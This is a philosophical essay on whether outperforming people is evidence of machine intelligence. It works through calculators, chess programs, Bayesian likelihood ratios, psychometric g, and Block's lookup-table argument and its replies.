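A basic microwave has no intelligence, but heating food doesn't require any. Heating food is like the contests of strength and speed that Turing kept out of his test, so as not to penalise "a man for losing in a race against an aeroplane". The microwave therefore fails the first condition, and is a counterexample only to the crude view that beating people at anything is a sign of intelligence.

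The microwave comparison is still useful for asking which part of a job requires thought. Making dinner from whatever is in the fridge takes some intelligence, but reheating it doesn't. "Finding software flaws" also covers several kinds of work, from working out what a programmer overlooked to trying millions of inputs, as a fuzzer does.

The calculator meets both conditions. When Turing wrote, "computer" could still mean a person who did sums for a living. He describes this person as following fixed rules from a book, with "no authority to deviate from them in any detail". One of the sums in his paper is 34,957 plus 70,764. Seven and four make eleven, so the person writes 1 and carries 1. Repeating this for the other columns, adding any carried 1, gives 105,721. A calculator uses the same kind of procedure in binary, so it is a counterexample to Montaigne's premise that similar effects show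 similar faculties.

Schoolchildren get credit for adding correctly even though somebody taught them how to carry, so a calculator shouldn't be denied credit just because its designers supplied the procedure. But unlike a calculator, a child can also work out that a problem calls for addition, or see that two loaves of bread can't have cost £900.

In Turing's paper, the sum is part of a sample conversation, and the answer, given after about thirty seconds, is 105,621. This is 100 too low, as it would be if someone forgot to carry into the hundreds column. The mistake may be deliberate, because Turing says later that a questioner could easily unmask a machine by its "deadly accuracy" at arithmetic, and that a machine playing his game would make mistakes on purpose. A machine can therefore lose the game by being better than people at sums, because this reveals that it is a machine. Turing did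 not think this settled whether the machine thinks, since he allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do.

A chess program is a more awkward case. In the traditional design, which Deep Blue followed, the program looks ahead through possible moves and replies and scores each position it reaches, with higher scores for positions that are better for the program. Suppose it has two possible moves, and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to the first move lead to positions scored +5 and −3, and the replies to the second lead to +1 and +2. The program assumes that the opponent will pick the reply with the lower score, so it values the first move at −3 and the second at +1, and plays the second. A strong program repeats this many moves deep and over an enormous number of positions.

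People need intelligence to play chess well, at least as much as they need it for arithmetic. A chess program's success is also harder to credit entirely to its designers. They wrote the rules for searching and scoring, but they didn't choose the moves, and Deep Blue's programmers could not have beaten Kasparov themselves.

Chess programs clearly show that something can outperform most people at one task without doing well at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that the cleverest chess program couldn't find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car couldn't make a legal move if someone held a chessboard up to its camera. Chess programs are weaker evidence that something can perform such a task without reasoning, because working out what an opponent would do and choosing a move accordingly is at least a little like reasoning. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Chilson and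 Schwitzgebel quote, describes programs that excel at chess and Go as having a "calculator-like kind of intelligence", which may be faint praise but still credits them with a kind of intelligence.

The more a task demands of people, the safer step 2 becomes, but the harder it is to be sure that a machine that does the task has no intelligence. The calculator is a convenient compromise between the microwave and the chess program, which is probably why people so often choose it as an example.

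### A little intelligence, or none

A defender can answer the calculator objection by granting the calculator a little intelligence of a narrow kind, as Chen and his co-authors do. Descartes considered a similar argument about animals. In the 1646 letter he admits that animals have organs much like ours, so someone might suppose they also have thoughts, only much less perfect ones. He replies that if animals thought as people do, they would have immortal souls. He sees no reason to believe this of some animals without believing it of all, and he thinks oysters and sponges are too imperfect for anyone to believe it of them.

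The part about souls will persuade few people today, but the difficulty about oysters applies to machines too. Someone who grants a calculator a little intelligence will probably have to grant some to a thermostat. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would accept that, since they start the scale with the simplest thing that can use information to achieve a goal.

The clock is a problem even for this generous view. A pendulum clock takes in nothing from outside, so if its owner sets it three hours wrong, it stays three hours wrong. It is hard to see what information it uses, so it presumably has no intelligence on Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition, yet it tells the time better than people can unaided. A defender could say that the position of the hands is information about the time, but the height of a burning candle would then count as information too. The clock therefore remains a counterexample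 to Montaigne's premise even if we grant calculators narrow intelligence.

The reply also makes the conclusion less important, because if Mythos Preview is intelligent only in the sense that a calculator is, Thomas Friedman had no reason to write a column about it.

Feser denies that calculators have intelligence "even of the 'narrow' kind", because he thinks that computers never respond to the meanings of symbols. This is easy to believe of a calculator, since the number a key stands for seems to depend only on the user. If someone swaps the plastic caps on the 6 and 9 keys, the machine still adds as before, and only the person reading the caps makes a mistake.

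If that is why the calculator has no intelligence, then the calculator adds very little to the case against language models. Feser's reason applies directly to every computer, so he doesn't need the calculator to make his case. Other people say a calculator isn't intelligent because it does one thing by a fixed recipe. That reason doesn't apply to a language model, or at least not without a further argument that the model's methods are also a fixed recipe. Someone who replies to the news about Mythos Preview with "calculators aren't intelligent either" may have either reason in mind, and needs to say what the calculator lacks before anyone can check whether the model lacks it too.

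### What one counterexample can refute

If a calculator has no intelligence, it is a counterexample to the claim that outperforming people guarantees intelligence. Outperforming people could still be evidence of intelligence.

Descartes himself never drew that conclusion, although he recognised that speech, like skill, can occur without thought. In the 1646 letter, he says that an owner can teach a magpie to say good-day to its mistress by giving it a titbit each time, and that the bird needs no thought to do this. He still held that words, or other signs that suit the topic, are the only outward behaviour that can show that a body contains a soul with thoughts and is not just a self-moving machine. The signs have to be relevant, which excludes parrots but includes the talk of the mad, and they must not express a passion, which excludes the magpie hoping for food.

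The *Discourse* takes the same view. Descartes gives two "very certain" ways to tell a machine in human shape from a real person, and both test performance. One is to see whether it fails at things that reason would let it do. The other is to talk to it. He could imagine a machine that cried out when touched in one place and asked a question when touched in another, but not one that arranged its words to answer whatever people said in front of it, as even the dullest human being can.

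Descartes, who brought the clock into this dispute, thought that some performances were excellent evidence of a mind. He discounted only those that a suitable arrangement of parts could produce, such as keeping time, and he thought that no such arrangement could ever produce conversation.

Language models now answer more or less whatever people say to them, so anyone who still trusts Descartes's test has to conclude that the models think. Most people would sooner doubt the test, and with good reason, because Descartes trusted it only because of his estimate of what machines could do. In 1637 a sensible conversation was overwhelming evidence of a mind, since nobody knew of anything without a mind that could hold one. A page of correct sums was good evidence too, until there were calculators. In both cases, the same performance became weaker evidence once people knew of more things that could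 produce it.

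## When doing a task well is evidence of intelligence

The likelihood ratio measures how strong such evidence is. It is the probability that an intelligent system would perform this well, divided by the probability that an unintelligent one would. If the ratio is 10, the performance is ten times as probable from an intelligent system, which is fairly strong evidence of intelligence. If it is 1, the performance is equally probable from either and is not evidence either way. If it is below 1, the performance is evidence against intelligence.

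How likely the system is to be intelligent also depends on how likely this seemed beforehand. Bayes' rule combines the two, and it is simplest with odds. (Odds of 3 to 1 are the same as a probability of 3 in 4.) If H is the hypothesis that the system is intelligent and E is the performance, then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not }H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not }H)}$$

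After a machine does a task well, the odds that it is intelligent are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Two people can therefore agree on the likelihood ratio, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether the machine is intelligent. If a sceptic starts at odds of 1 to 10,000 and an enthusiast at 1 to 1, a likelihood ratio of 10 takes the sceptic to 1 to 1,000 and the enthusiast to 10 to 1.

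### One multiplication, three performers

Multiplying two eight-digit numbers by hand takes 64 small multiplications, a lot of carrying and a long addition, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. In this example only, "intelligent" means able to work through unfamiliar problems about as well as an ordinary adult. The probabilities that follow are invented.

A doctor wants to know whether a patient can still reason normally after a blow to the head, and thinks the odds are even. The patient does a multiplication problem on paper and gets it right. If 40% of people with normal reasoning would get it right, and only 1% of people with badly impaired reasoning, the likelihood ratio is 40, so the odds rise to 40 to 1, a probability of about 98%. The doctor would have learned much less from a wrong answer, since most people with normal reasoning would get it wrong too.

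Now someone finds a sealed box with a keypad and a screen, types in the same two numbers, and reads off the right product. The finder thinks one such box in a hundred is intelligent, so the odds start at 1 to 99. An intelligent box would get the answer right 90% of the time, but 45% of unintelligent boxes would also get it right, because they contain a calculating chip and have a screen long enough to show sixteen digits. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 2, and the odds rise to 2 to 99, a probability of about 2%.

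Finally, the finder opens the box and sees an ordinary calculator. Calculators almost always multiply correctly and would do so whether or not they counted as intelligent, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

| Performer | Chance of success if intelligent | Chance of success if not | Likelihood ratio | Odds before | Odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 40% | 1% | 40 | 1 to 1 | 40 to 1 |
| Unknown box | 90% | 45% | 2 | 1 to 99 | 2 to 99 |
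| Known calculator | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1 | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 10,000 |

The calculator starts with lower odds of being intelligent than the unknown box because the finder has seen what is inside the calculator, not because of the multiplication.

The same correct answer is strong evidence in the first case, weak in the second and worthless in the third. What changes most is the chance that something unintelligent would succeed, which is a total over all the routes by which it could:

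$$P(E \mid \text{not }H) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{not }H)\, P(E \mid r, \text{not }H)$$

Here each r is a route, such as a calculating chip or a lucky guess. Chips account for almost all of the 45%, because lucky guesses at sixteen-digit numbers are so rare. In 1600 there were no such chips. If only one unintelligent box in a million could have produced the answer then, the likelihood ratio would have been 900,000. Odds of 1 to 99 would have become about 9,000 to 1, so the finder would have been right to suspect that someone was hiding in the box.

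Repeating the multiplication test adds little evidence, because nearly every unintelligent box that gets one product right has a calculating chip and will get the next thousand right too. Asking the box whether two loaves of bread could cost £900 would be a much better test, because a calculating chip is no use for that. Similarly, finding many software flaws is little more evidence of intelligence than finding one if a single unintelligent method could have found them all.

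Beating people by a wide margin can even weaken the evidence for intelligence. Suppose the box gives the product in a thousandth of a second. Every box with a chip would be that fast, but perhaps only 20% of intelligent boxes would, because the rest work it out step by step. The likelihood ratio falls to 20/45, or about 0.44, so the fast answer is evidence against intelligence.

Opening the box removes even the small amount of evidence that the product gave. Let M be a description of the mechanism that already settles whether the machine will get the answer right. Then

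$$P(E \mid H, M) = P(E \mid \text{not }H, M)$$

and watching the machine succeed adds nothing. Any remaining evidence has to come from the mechanism itself, and it can point either way. If the finder had opened the box and found a very small person with a pencil, the odds would have shot up.

The description must be detailed enough to predict the performance, as a calculator's circuit diagram is. "It's only a computer" is too vague, and so is the fact that a language model learned to predict text, since nobody could work out from that alone whether the model would find a flaw in an unfamiliar program. Success at such a task can still be evidence about what the training produced.

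### Why one good score predicts others in people

We can learn something about a person's intelligence from a single test, without examining how their mind works, because scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across a population. People with better verbal skills, for example, also tend to have better spatial skills, better memories and faster reactions to simple problems. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between two tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

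Suppose both tests use the usual IQ scale, on which the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. People who score 130 on one test will score about 114 on the other, on average, though individual scores will typically differ from that average by about 13 points. So someone who does much better than most people on one test is probably above average on the other, but by much less.

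Charles Spearman proposed an explanation in 1904 in *“General Intelligence,” Objectively Determined and Measured*. In its simplest form, each score is a mixture of one ingredient common to all the tests, called the general factor or g, and another ingredient peculiar to that test:

$$x_i = \lambda g + \sqrt{1-\lambda^2}\; s_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a person's score on test i, $s_i$ is the part specific to that test, and $\lambda$ determines how much g contributes to the score. g and the $s_i$ are independent of one another, and all scores have a variance of 1. The general factor then accounts for $\lambda^2$ of the variance in each test, and any two tests correlate at $\lambda^2$. A typical correlation of 0.45 therefore means that the general factor accounts for 45% of the variance in each test.

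Real tests measure g to different degrees, but the share of the variance in scores that it explains is close to this figure. Ilić and Gignac give 40 to 50%, and *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives 40 to 60%. The pattern also holds outside rich Western countries. *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* analysed 97 samples with a total of 52,340 people, and the first factor explained 45.9% of the variance on average. Still, roughly half of the variance in people's scores comes from something other than g.

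Psychologists disagree about what g is. They usually interpret it as a real attribute of people that causes them to do well or badly on many tests. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes a rival view, the sampling model, in which any two tests correlate because they draw on some of the same basic processes. In this model, tests that each measured only a single ability would not correlate.

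Predictions about people work equally well on either interpretation, but neither supports the same prediction about a calculator. A calculator doesn't share people's general attribute, if there is one, and it doesn't do sums using the processes that people also use for vocabulary. A correlation across people describes only how people differ from one another.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply this to language models, some of which score above the human average on IQ tests. They deny that this establishes general intelligence, because the puzzles in such tests correlate with wider abilities "in one species" at best. That is a little too strict, since Ilić and Gignac cite studies that found general factors in orangutans, dogs and deer. But a general factor in dogs compares dogs with dogs. Nobody could use it to infer from a bloodhound's nose that the animal would beat people at arithmetic. (Ilić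 and Gignac found a general factor across language models too, which likewise compares models with other models.)

### Skills that stay narrow

Even a human's score can mislead if the person achieved it in an unusual way. Around 1978, a tester who met someone who could repeat 79 random digits after hearing them once would have assumed that the person had an exceptional memory. Most people can repeat about seven, and earlier researchers had linked memory span to intelligence test scores.

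Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, watched a student known as SF learn to recall long sequences of digits. His memory and intelligence were average for a college student. They read him digits at one a second, and he repeated them in order. Each sequence was one digit longer than the last if he had got the last one right, and one digit shorter if he hadn't. On the fourth day he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth his score jumped, and he said he had started using a trick.

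SF, a good long-distance runner, was turning the digits into running times. The sequence 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Some groups of digits can't be times, so he later added other codes. He remembered 896 as a very old man of 89.6, and 1943 as near the end of the Second World War. He also developed a structure for retrieving the groups in the right order.

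Ericsson, Chase and Faloon's *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) gives his digit span as 79 after more than 230 hours of practice, and the longer account in *Skilled Memory* gives it as about 80 after more than 250 hours. His span for random consonants, which he couldn't encode as running times, was still about seven.

The 79 digits are therefore very weak evidence that SF had a good memory for anything else. They are better evidence of persistence, and of some ingenuity, because he invented the code himself. A second runner, DD, also greatly increased his span, but he followed instructions to use SF's method, so his score is not evidence of ingenuity.

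Norris, Hall and Gathercole (2019), in *Can short-term memory be trained?*, found a similar limit in people who were not exceptional performers. They divided 80 adults into four groups of 20, one of which practised remembering digits on a screen for 20 sessions. That group improved, but the improvement did not carry over to letters on the screen, or even to the same digits read aloud. Another group practised noticing changes of colour and also got better at noticing changes in the angle of lines. So practice on one task can help with a similar one, but doesn't always, even when the two tasks look almost identical.

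*The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Chess skill had an average correlation of 0.24 with four broad abilities (reasoning, knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed), so each accounted for about 6% of the variance in skill on average. The correlation was 0.35 with numerical ability but only 0.13 with visual and spatial ability, which one might expect to matter most in a board game.

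For full-scale IQ, the average correlation was 0.10 and not statistically significant. This is weak evidence, because there were only six results and one group of elite young players lowered the average. In that group, players with higher IQs tended to play worse. Without that group, the average is 0.24 again.

The correlation between chess skill and reasoning was 0.32 among unranked players but 0.14 among ranked ones. Ericsson has long argued that experts' acquired methods let them get around the limits of their general abilities, and this result fits that view but is far from proof of it. The ranked players varied less in strength than chess players generally do, which lowers any correlation. Also, all the adult players were ranked while most of the young ones weren't, so the effects of skill and age are hard to separate.

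Among chess players, being stronger than most is modest evidence of good reasoning. Playing seriously at all may be better evidence. In the five studies that reported IQs, the players averaged about 120, perhaps because people who reason well are more likely to take up chess.

Calendar calculators are people who can quickly name the day of the week for a date far in the past or future. O'Connor et al. (2000), in *Calendrical calculation and intelligence*, tested ten with IQs between 50 and 97. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* names two distinguished mathematicians, Aitken and Conway, who had the same skill. According to Tes' *It will happen on the 32nd of the month*, a professor of mathematics at Princeton was faster than all but one of six savants, people whose talent far exceeds their general level of ability. If we know only that someone has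 this skill, we can infer very little about their general intelligence.

Naming the weekday of a date is also easier than it looks. A date moves forward one weekday each year, or two when a leap day comes in between, and the pattern normally repeats every 28 years. Since 18 September 1990 was a Tuesday, 18 September 2018 was too. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (Hughes, Ward and colleagues, 2018) describes a series of tutorials that taught such rules to autistic people with and without savant skills, and to people with neither autism nor savant skills.

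General ability still plays a part. In a small sample of ten calendar calculators, O'Connor et al. found that those with higher IQs were more accurate, and concluded that the talent depends on intelligence. People can become calendar calculators without much intelligence, but greater intelligence may make them better at it.

Sometimes the details of a performance show which method the performer used. The savant Daniel Tammet divided 13 by 97 in his head and said the digits aloud. Dividing any smaller whole number by 97 gives the same 96 repeating digits, starting at a different place, so anyone who memorises them can recite the answer without dividing. *Dazzled by the Mystery of Mentalism* reports that Ronald Doerfler, who knows such techniques, reasoned that a person reciting from memory would slow down between memorised chunks, and Tammet did. Slowing down at exactly those points is much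 more likely when reciting than when calculating, so it is good evidence that he was reciting, even though every digit was correct.

### What predicts skill in security work

The argument from performance assumes that people need intelligence for the task. Researchers have hardly tested this for hacking, though few people would doubt it. Treadway's *Comparing the Cognitive Abilities of Hackers and Non-Hackers Using a Self-Report Questionnaire* points out that there is little research on hacking and IQ, although the media usually portray hackers as highly intelligent. The doctoral thesis *Securing cyberspace* found no earlier systematic study of the cognitive skills of ethical hackers, who are trained to protect systems by looking for weaknesses in them.

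That thesis linked performance on hacking-related tasks to mental rotation, the ability to rotate shapes in one's head. It also suggested a role for systemizing, the drive to find and analyse the rules of how something works. Harvey, Bolgan and colleagues (2016), in *Systemizers Are Better Code-Breakers*, gave a code-breaking task to ethical hackers and novices, and found that people who reported more systemizing did better. Hughes and colleagues found that systemizing also distinguished savants from other autistic people. So at least one trait associated with hacking skill is also associated with skills that can be very narrow, though this evidence relies partly on self-reports.

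Other studies looked at jobs in cyber defence and military operations. Uhl, Burbelo and colleagues (2020), in *Predictors of Cyber Performance*, measured knowledge, interests, cognitive aptitude and personality. The best predictors of supervisors' ratings were knowledge of the field and, oddly, interest in physical activities. In *Investigating Cyber Performance*, two measures of attention predicted 53 to 60% of the variance in how well network analysts detected security incidents. That is remarkably high for two measures and worth checking in another sample. *Cyber knowledge is here, but not evenly distributed* found that a computer science background, being a gamer and general academic ability best predicted what people knew about cybersecurity.

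Finding an unknown flaw in a program is a different task from breaking codes, spotting intrusions or pleasing a supervisor. People who are good at finding flaws plausibly also tend to reason well about other things. But nobody seems to have measured how strong the link is, and the figures for chess suggest that it need not be strong just because the work is difficult.

### Fair and unfair revisions

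Calendar calculation is less impressive once somebody has explained the 28-year cycle. Similarly, in what is called the AI effect, people tend to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel repeat a complaint attributed to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence," that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore."

Arithmetic lost much of its prestige before calculating machines were common enough to threaten anyone's pride. The historian Lorraine Daston has described how calculation, which Enlightenment thinkers associated with intelligence, came to look like routine labour around the end of the eighteenth century. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the production of enormous mathematical tables like a factory. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, and most of the workers only had to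 add and subtract, so they could produce difficult calculations without needing to understand them.

People saw skill at chess as evidence of intelligence for longer. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and want to talk about poetry. In 1997, Deep Blue, a program that could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

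Someone who shared Hofstadter's view in 1979 might have given a generally intelligent program a 50% chance of beating the world champion and any other program a 1 in 1,000 chance, which is a likelihood ratio of 500. After the match, this person had to accept either that Deep Blue was generally intelligent or that 1 in 1,000 was much too low. Since Deep Blue could only play chess, the obvious choice was to revise the estimate. If other programs really have a 40% chance, the ratio is only 1.25.

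A less flattering reading is that people change the standard to protect a conclusion they have already reached. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever machines meet the definition, so that humans stay special. The article also mentions a friend of its writer who thought that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, and perhaps superhuman.

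The main evidence that critics are cheating is that the standard always seems to move away from the machines, but this is about equally probable if they are learning. People discover that a task can be done without intelligence when an unintelligent machine does it, so the tasks they stop counting as evidence of intelligence will all be ones that machines can do. The pattern therefore doesn't show which critics are learning and which are cheating.

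Critics as a group can seem to keep changing their minds about what counts as evidence of intelligence, even if each critic has held the same view all along. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025 and barely made the news. A critic who had praised the test for years and rejected it that week would need to explain the change, but Ned Block would not, because he had argued decades earlier, with his Blockhead example, that behaviour could never guarantee intelligence.

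Revising the view that a task requires intelligence is fair when there is evidence, beyond a machine's success at the task, that the machine did it without intelligence. There was plenty of such evidence for Deep Blue. Its programmers could explain how it searched through moves, and it was plainly useless at everything except chess. By contrast, the argument that chess can't require intelligence because a machine has mastered it assumes that the machine has no intelligence, which is what the two sides disagree about.

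Discovering an unintelligent method for a task should also make success weaker evidence of intelligence only when the performer could have used that method. People can't search through enormous numbers of positions, so Deep Blue's victory is no reason to be less impressed by a ten-year-old who beats adults at chess. And a method that works for chess may not work for conversation or for finding flaws in software. Someone who wants to discount a machine's success at those tasks has to show that it used, or at least probably used, some other unintelligent method.

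Some critics instead say that whatever a computer does is just computation. That can be a consistent position, and Feser, who thinks computers never respond to meaning, holds something close to it. He isn't moving the goalposts, because he never put them anywhere that a computer could reach. But the position has a cost that its supporters sometimes forget. If success is equally probable from intelligent and unintelligent machines, then so is failure:

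$$P(E \mid H) = P(E \mid \text{not }H) \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{not }E \mid H) = P(\text{not }E \mid \text{not }H)$$

A critic who counts a chatbot's silly mistakes as evidence that it has no intelligence has to give some credit for its successes, and so can't also say that no performance could be evidence of intelligence.

Agreeing on the standard before seeing the result makes cheating harder, but not impossible. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under an agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft revised in October 2025, a panel of experts must verify any claim by OpenAI to have built it. The panel will still have to decide what counts as "most" and as "economically valuable", but it can't easily switch to an unrelated test afterwards.

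In software security, people had partly revised what counts as evidence of intelligence before language models arrived, because fuzzers had been finding crashes by brute repetition for years. Someone who is unimpressed when a language model finds that sort of crash is therefore not changing their standard. But if the model finds a flaw that fuzzers missed after running the same code millions of times, that person needs to suggest another way it could have been found without intelligence.

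## Whether it matters how the task is done

The crudest way to do a task without intelligence is to have all the answers already. Ned Block used an imaginary machine of this kind, which philosophers now call Blockhead, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, which even a dull person has.

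### A reply for every conversation

Block's argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite.
2. In principle, a team of programmers could go through them all and store every one in which the second speaker's replies make sense.
3. A machine that searches this list can reply sensibly to anything a questioner types for an hour.
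4. The machine only looks up sentences that other people thought of, so it has no intelligence.
5. So the capacity to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and the process behind the replies matters too.

The machine is very simple. When the questioner types a sentence, it finds all the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the second line. When the questioner answers, it looks for conversations that begin with those three lines and types the fourth. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster".

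Most of the dispute is about step 4. Someone could object that every computer program owes its cleverness to its programmers. Block replies that a machine built with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as a child's intelligence isn't really its parents'. But if his table makes a clever pun, one of the programmers, say Jones, thought of that pun for that very conversation, and colleagues could say how clever Jones was.

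Block also describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, playing black against one and white against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves in the other game, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. He is certain to win one game and lose the other, or draw both, which is a superb result for someone who may barely know the rules. Once we know that he used this method, and that he read about it in a comic book, we can't infer anything about his intelligence from the result.

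Block says that an identical table would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, with no authors to copy from, because looking things up is such elementary processing. He admits that he can't say much about what richer processing would involve. He also doesn't require a machine to work as people do. If friendly Martians turned out to have very different psychological mechanisms from ours, he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. His argument shows only that at least one kind of process doesn't count as intelligent.

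### How large the table would be

Block's own estimate starts with about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows up to 500 characters per question and gets about 10³⁶⁷ possible questions at each turn. The observable universe has room for only about 10¹⁸⁵ cubes with sides of one Planck length, a distance far smaller than an atomic nucleus. For 50 turns he puts the table at about 10¹⁷·⁵⁰⁰ entries. (His own figures multiply to 10¹⁸·³⁵⁰, but neither table would fit anywhere.)

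Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, turns the question round and works out how long a conversation the largest possible table could sustain. He takes English to carry about 5 bits of information per word, and people to speak about 200 words a minute. That comes to 16.7 bits a second, so after T seconds there are about 2^(16.7T) different conversations to prepare for. A memory of N bits therefore runs out after

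$$T = \frac{\log_2 N}{16.7}$$

seconds. Storing one bit in every Planck-sized cube of the universe would give N a value of about 2⁶¹⁰, which is enough for 37 seconds. Making the memory bigger hardly helps, because doubling it adds only 0.06 of a second. Making it smaller does help in one way, since a signal from the far side of a universe-sized memory would take billions of years to arrive. Allowing for this brings the limit down to about 27 seconds. A more realistic machine, a mile in radius and storing a terabit in each cubic centimetre, would last less than 6 seconds.

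Block considered the objection that his machine would be too large to exist, and thought it irrelevant. He was arguing against a claim about what intelligence is, and an imaginary case can refute a claim of that kind. He seems to be right. If intelligence were just the capacity to reply sensibly, anything with that capacity would be intelligent, including a machine that could never be built.

Size matters a great deal, however, if good conversation is meant only as evidence of intelligence, because a method that can't exist doesn't make an unintelligent system any more likely to succeed. In his earlier paper, Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle, but points out that any machine that keeps up a long enough conversation can't have memorised it.

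The machine could still have been lucky with the questions, so he also works out how quickly more questions reduce that risk. Suppose it answers more than three-quarters of k randomly chosen questions well. If it could really handle no more than half of all possible questions, the chance of such a good result would be less than

$$e^{-k/16}$$

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

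A system that doesn't use a lookup table may still use some other unintelligent method. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies any two eight-digit numbers with one small circuit rather than a table of the roughly 10¹⁶ possible pairs. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, and leaves open whether some other argument against the Turing test succeeds.

Anyone who rules out the table because of its size accepts that more than behaviour matters. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an explosion in the resources required. Block answered that this adds a condition about what happens inside the machine, which is what he had been arguing for.

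### Where the answers come from

McDermott thinks people accept step 4 too easily because they haven't asked how anyone would make the table. If an actor in another room types Aunt Bertha's replies live, that is plainly cheating, because the questioner is talking to a person. Now suppose that a huge cast of actors prepares a reply to every possible next question, and a machine plays back the one that fits. The questioner is still talking to the actors, after a short delay. The actors could prepare replies two questions ahead, then three, and eventually for the whole hour. McDermott sees no point at which the questioner stops talking to them, so he disqualifies the finished table from the test.

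He then suggests a way to make the table without actors. Suppose scientists wrote a program that modelled a person's mind well enough to be intelligent. Compilers, which turn programmers' code into something a computer can run, often rewrite a program to make it faster without changing what it does. A compiler could replace the instruction "read the question and work out a reply" with a separate branch for every possible question. Each branch's question is already known, so the compiler can work out the reply in advance and store it. Repeating this for every later question turns the whole program into a list of questions and stored replies, which is Block's table. The program's behaviour stays the same throughout, and McDermott finds no plausible step at which its intelligence could have disappeared. He concludes that we can't simply dismiss the table as unintelligent.

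This is ingenious, but the compiler can only fill in a reply by running the model on the question. By the end it has run the model through every possible conversation, and the table plays back the results. McDermott's reasoning about the actors then seems to apply to the model too. If a recording of actors doesn't count as intelligent, it is hard to see why a recording of a program should. The lack of an obvious step at which the intelligence disappears is also weak evidence that it remains, since a man can go bald without there being an obvious hair whose loss makes him bald.

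Barring a cosmic accident, something intelligent must have produced the replies in either version of the table. A sensible conversation with Blockhead would therefore still be good evidence of intelligence, but that intelligence would belong to the programmers, the actors or the original model.

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine has no intelligence, but thinks that its linguistic behaviour shows this and that its inner process is irrelevant. He compares the machine to a suitor who woos someone by reciting poetry that a friend whispers to him. Following Wittgenstein, he says that as far as psychology is concerned, "there may be chaos inside".

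Block designed the machine to say exactly what an intelligent person might say, so it seems we can judge it unintelligent by its behaviour only if "behaviour" includes where the words come from. We can deny the suitor credit for the poem without knowing anything about his brain, because we only need to know about the friend. But this explanation doesn't obviously work for the table that came about by accident, because nobody supplied its words. To call that table unintelligent, we seem to need Block's reason, which is about how the table works.

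### Imitation and stage magic

Feser also thinks that the method matters, but he rules out far more than tables. He compares computers with stage magicians. Even if real magic existed, he says, a magician such as David Copperfield wouldn't be doing it, because sleight of hand is an ordinary method. Similarly, he thinks a computer can't be thinking, because its methods never respond to meaning. The letters of the word "love" usually express the concept of love, so a program that is good at arranging letters can produce what a thinking person might write. Occasionally the letters don't express that concept, and the program makes a mistake. More data or a better algorithm may fix the mistake, but Feser says that this only makes the illusion more convincing.

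Something built as an imitation can still be the real thing. A laboratory that sets out to imitate natural diamonds, for example, can make real ones. Feser's argument therefore also depends on his further claim that a computer's methods could never amount to thinking.

A magician's trick that ordinary methods can explain is by definition not magic, but the definition of thinking doesn't rule out physical processes. Nerve cells respond to electrical and chemical signals, and presumably not to the meanings of words, yet people think. The reader who questioned Feser about brain damage made a related point, asking how people could learn meanings when they too have access only to sounds and other people's behaviour. Feser, whose book on human nature is called *Immortal Souls*, presumably doesn't believe that nerve cells alone produce thought. But he gives those who do believe it no reason to think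 that computers are like stage magicians.

Block once had a similar doubt about a much more sophisticated imitation, an imagined robot whose computer contains a full description of your psychology, works out what you would say, and says it. In 1981 he suggested that the robot might simulate your thoughts without having any of its own. Shieber reports that Block later said this suggestion went too far.

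### Judging machines as people judge each other

In a February 2026 article quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue that nobody applies such tests to other people. They say people infer one another's understanding "from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" rather than by looking inside one another's heads, and they want people to judge machines in the same way. According to Johnson's University of California summary of the article, they also hold that intelligence needn't work as it does in people, because the human brain is only one of the possible designs.

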